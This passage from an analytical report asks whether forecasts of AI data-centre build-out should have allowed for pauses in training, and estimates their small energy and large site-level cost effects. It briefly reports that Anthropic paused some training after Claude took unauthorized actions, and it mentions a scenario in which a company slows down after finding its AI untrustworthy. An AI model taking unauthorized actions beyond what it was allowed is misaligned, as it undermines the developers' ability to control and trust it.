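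The IEA's cases do not mention such a halt. Its slow case, Headwinds, allows for weak revenue, high interest rates, trade restrictions, local obstacles and electricity supply problems. CFG's conditions include an international agreement, but that would be a decision by governments. Aschenbrenner's series of cluster sizes does not include a pause. *AI 2027* comes closest, because in one of its two endings the leading company slows down after finding signs that its AI can't be trusted. Even in that ending, the company ends up with a larger share of the world's computing power.

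The idea of a pause was already public in March 2023, when thousands of people signed an open letter asking developers to pause their largest training runs for at least six months. Anthropic still did not expect to need one. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026) reports that the company had said earlier that it wouldn't have to stop if people followed its safety rules.

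Including a pause would have barely changed the running example. Suppose the pauses had together switched off 5 GW of chips, about four sites the size of Colossus 2, for six weeks. That would have saved 5 TWh, or 1% of what the world's data centres used in 2025, far too little to notice in the IEA's figures. The real saving was probably smaller, because the companies could use the chips for other work.

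The new safety measures also need computing power. OpenAI expected its controls to add an average of 20% to the computing needed for parts of training, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). 張 cites a Bloomberg analysis concluding that even a deliberate slowdown would have little effect on AI chip revenue in 2026 and 2027, partly because of this added demand. Developers could therefore train more slowly and still buy as many chips, but a planner checking scenarios for consistency might have deleted that combination.

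Investors were less sure. When talk of a slowdown spread in September, an index of chipmakers' shares fell 6% in five days, according to The Business Times' *Chipmaker stocks will weather any AI slowdown*.

The larger shock to the build-out that autumn came from causes already in the IEA's Headwinds case. *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers* (MacCarthy and Klaus, 2026) puts the stock-market losses of early November at about $3 trillion and attributes them to weak AI revenue, though some investors blamed the US midterm elections. It cites the research firm Gartner's estimate that the industry will spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 and earn only $3.6 trillion in related revenue. The article is an opinion piece, but other evidence points the same way. The research firm SemiAnalysis cut its forecast of spending on AI accelerators in 2030 to $923 billion.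 EconoTimes' *SemiAnalysis Cuts 2030 AI Accelerator Spending Forecast to $923 Billion* (2026) attributes the cut to slower revenue growth at AI developers, tighter financing and construction delays. On this evidence, the causes included in the IEA's cases have so far mattered more than the pauses they left out.

A pause matters much more to the owner of a single site. If the $45 billion site loses its value evenly over five years, each idle week costs about $170 million, and six weeks cost about $1 billion. A scenario that included a pause would have led the owner to ask who pays for those weeks and whether the site could serve customers while training stopped. Anthropic warns in its filing that pauses could delay revenue and put the company behind its competitors, so a long pause might also make lenders more cautious.

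None of this would justify suspending the running example's scenarios. The authors should log the pauses and add to the next version the assumption that there will be no long halt in training. They might agree to suspend the scenarios if two leading developers stop their largest training runs for more than six months within the same year. Six idle months would cost the owner of the 1 GW site about $4.5 billion, or 30% of the profit it expected if demand held.
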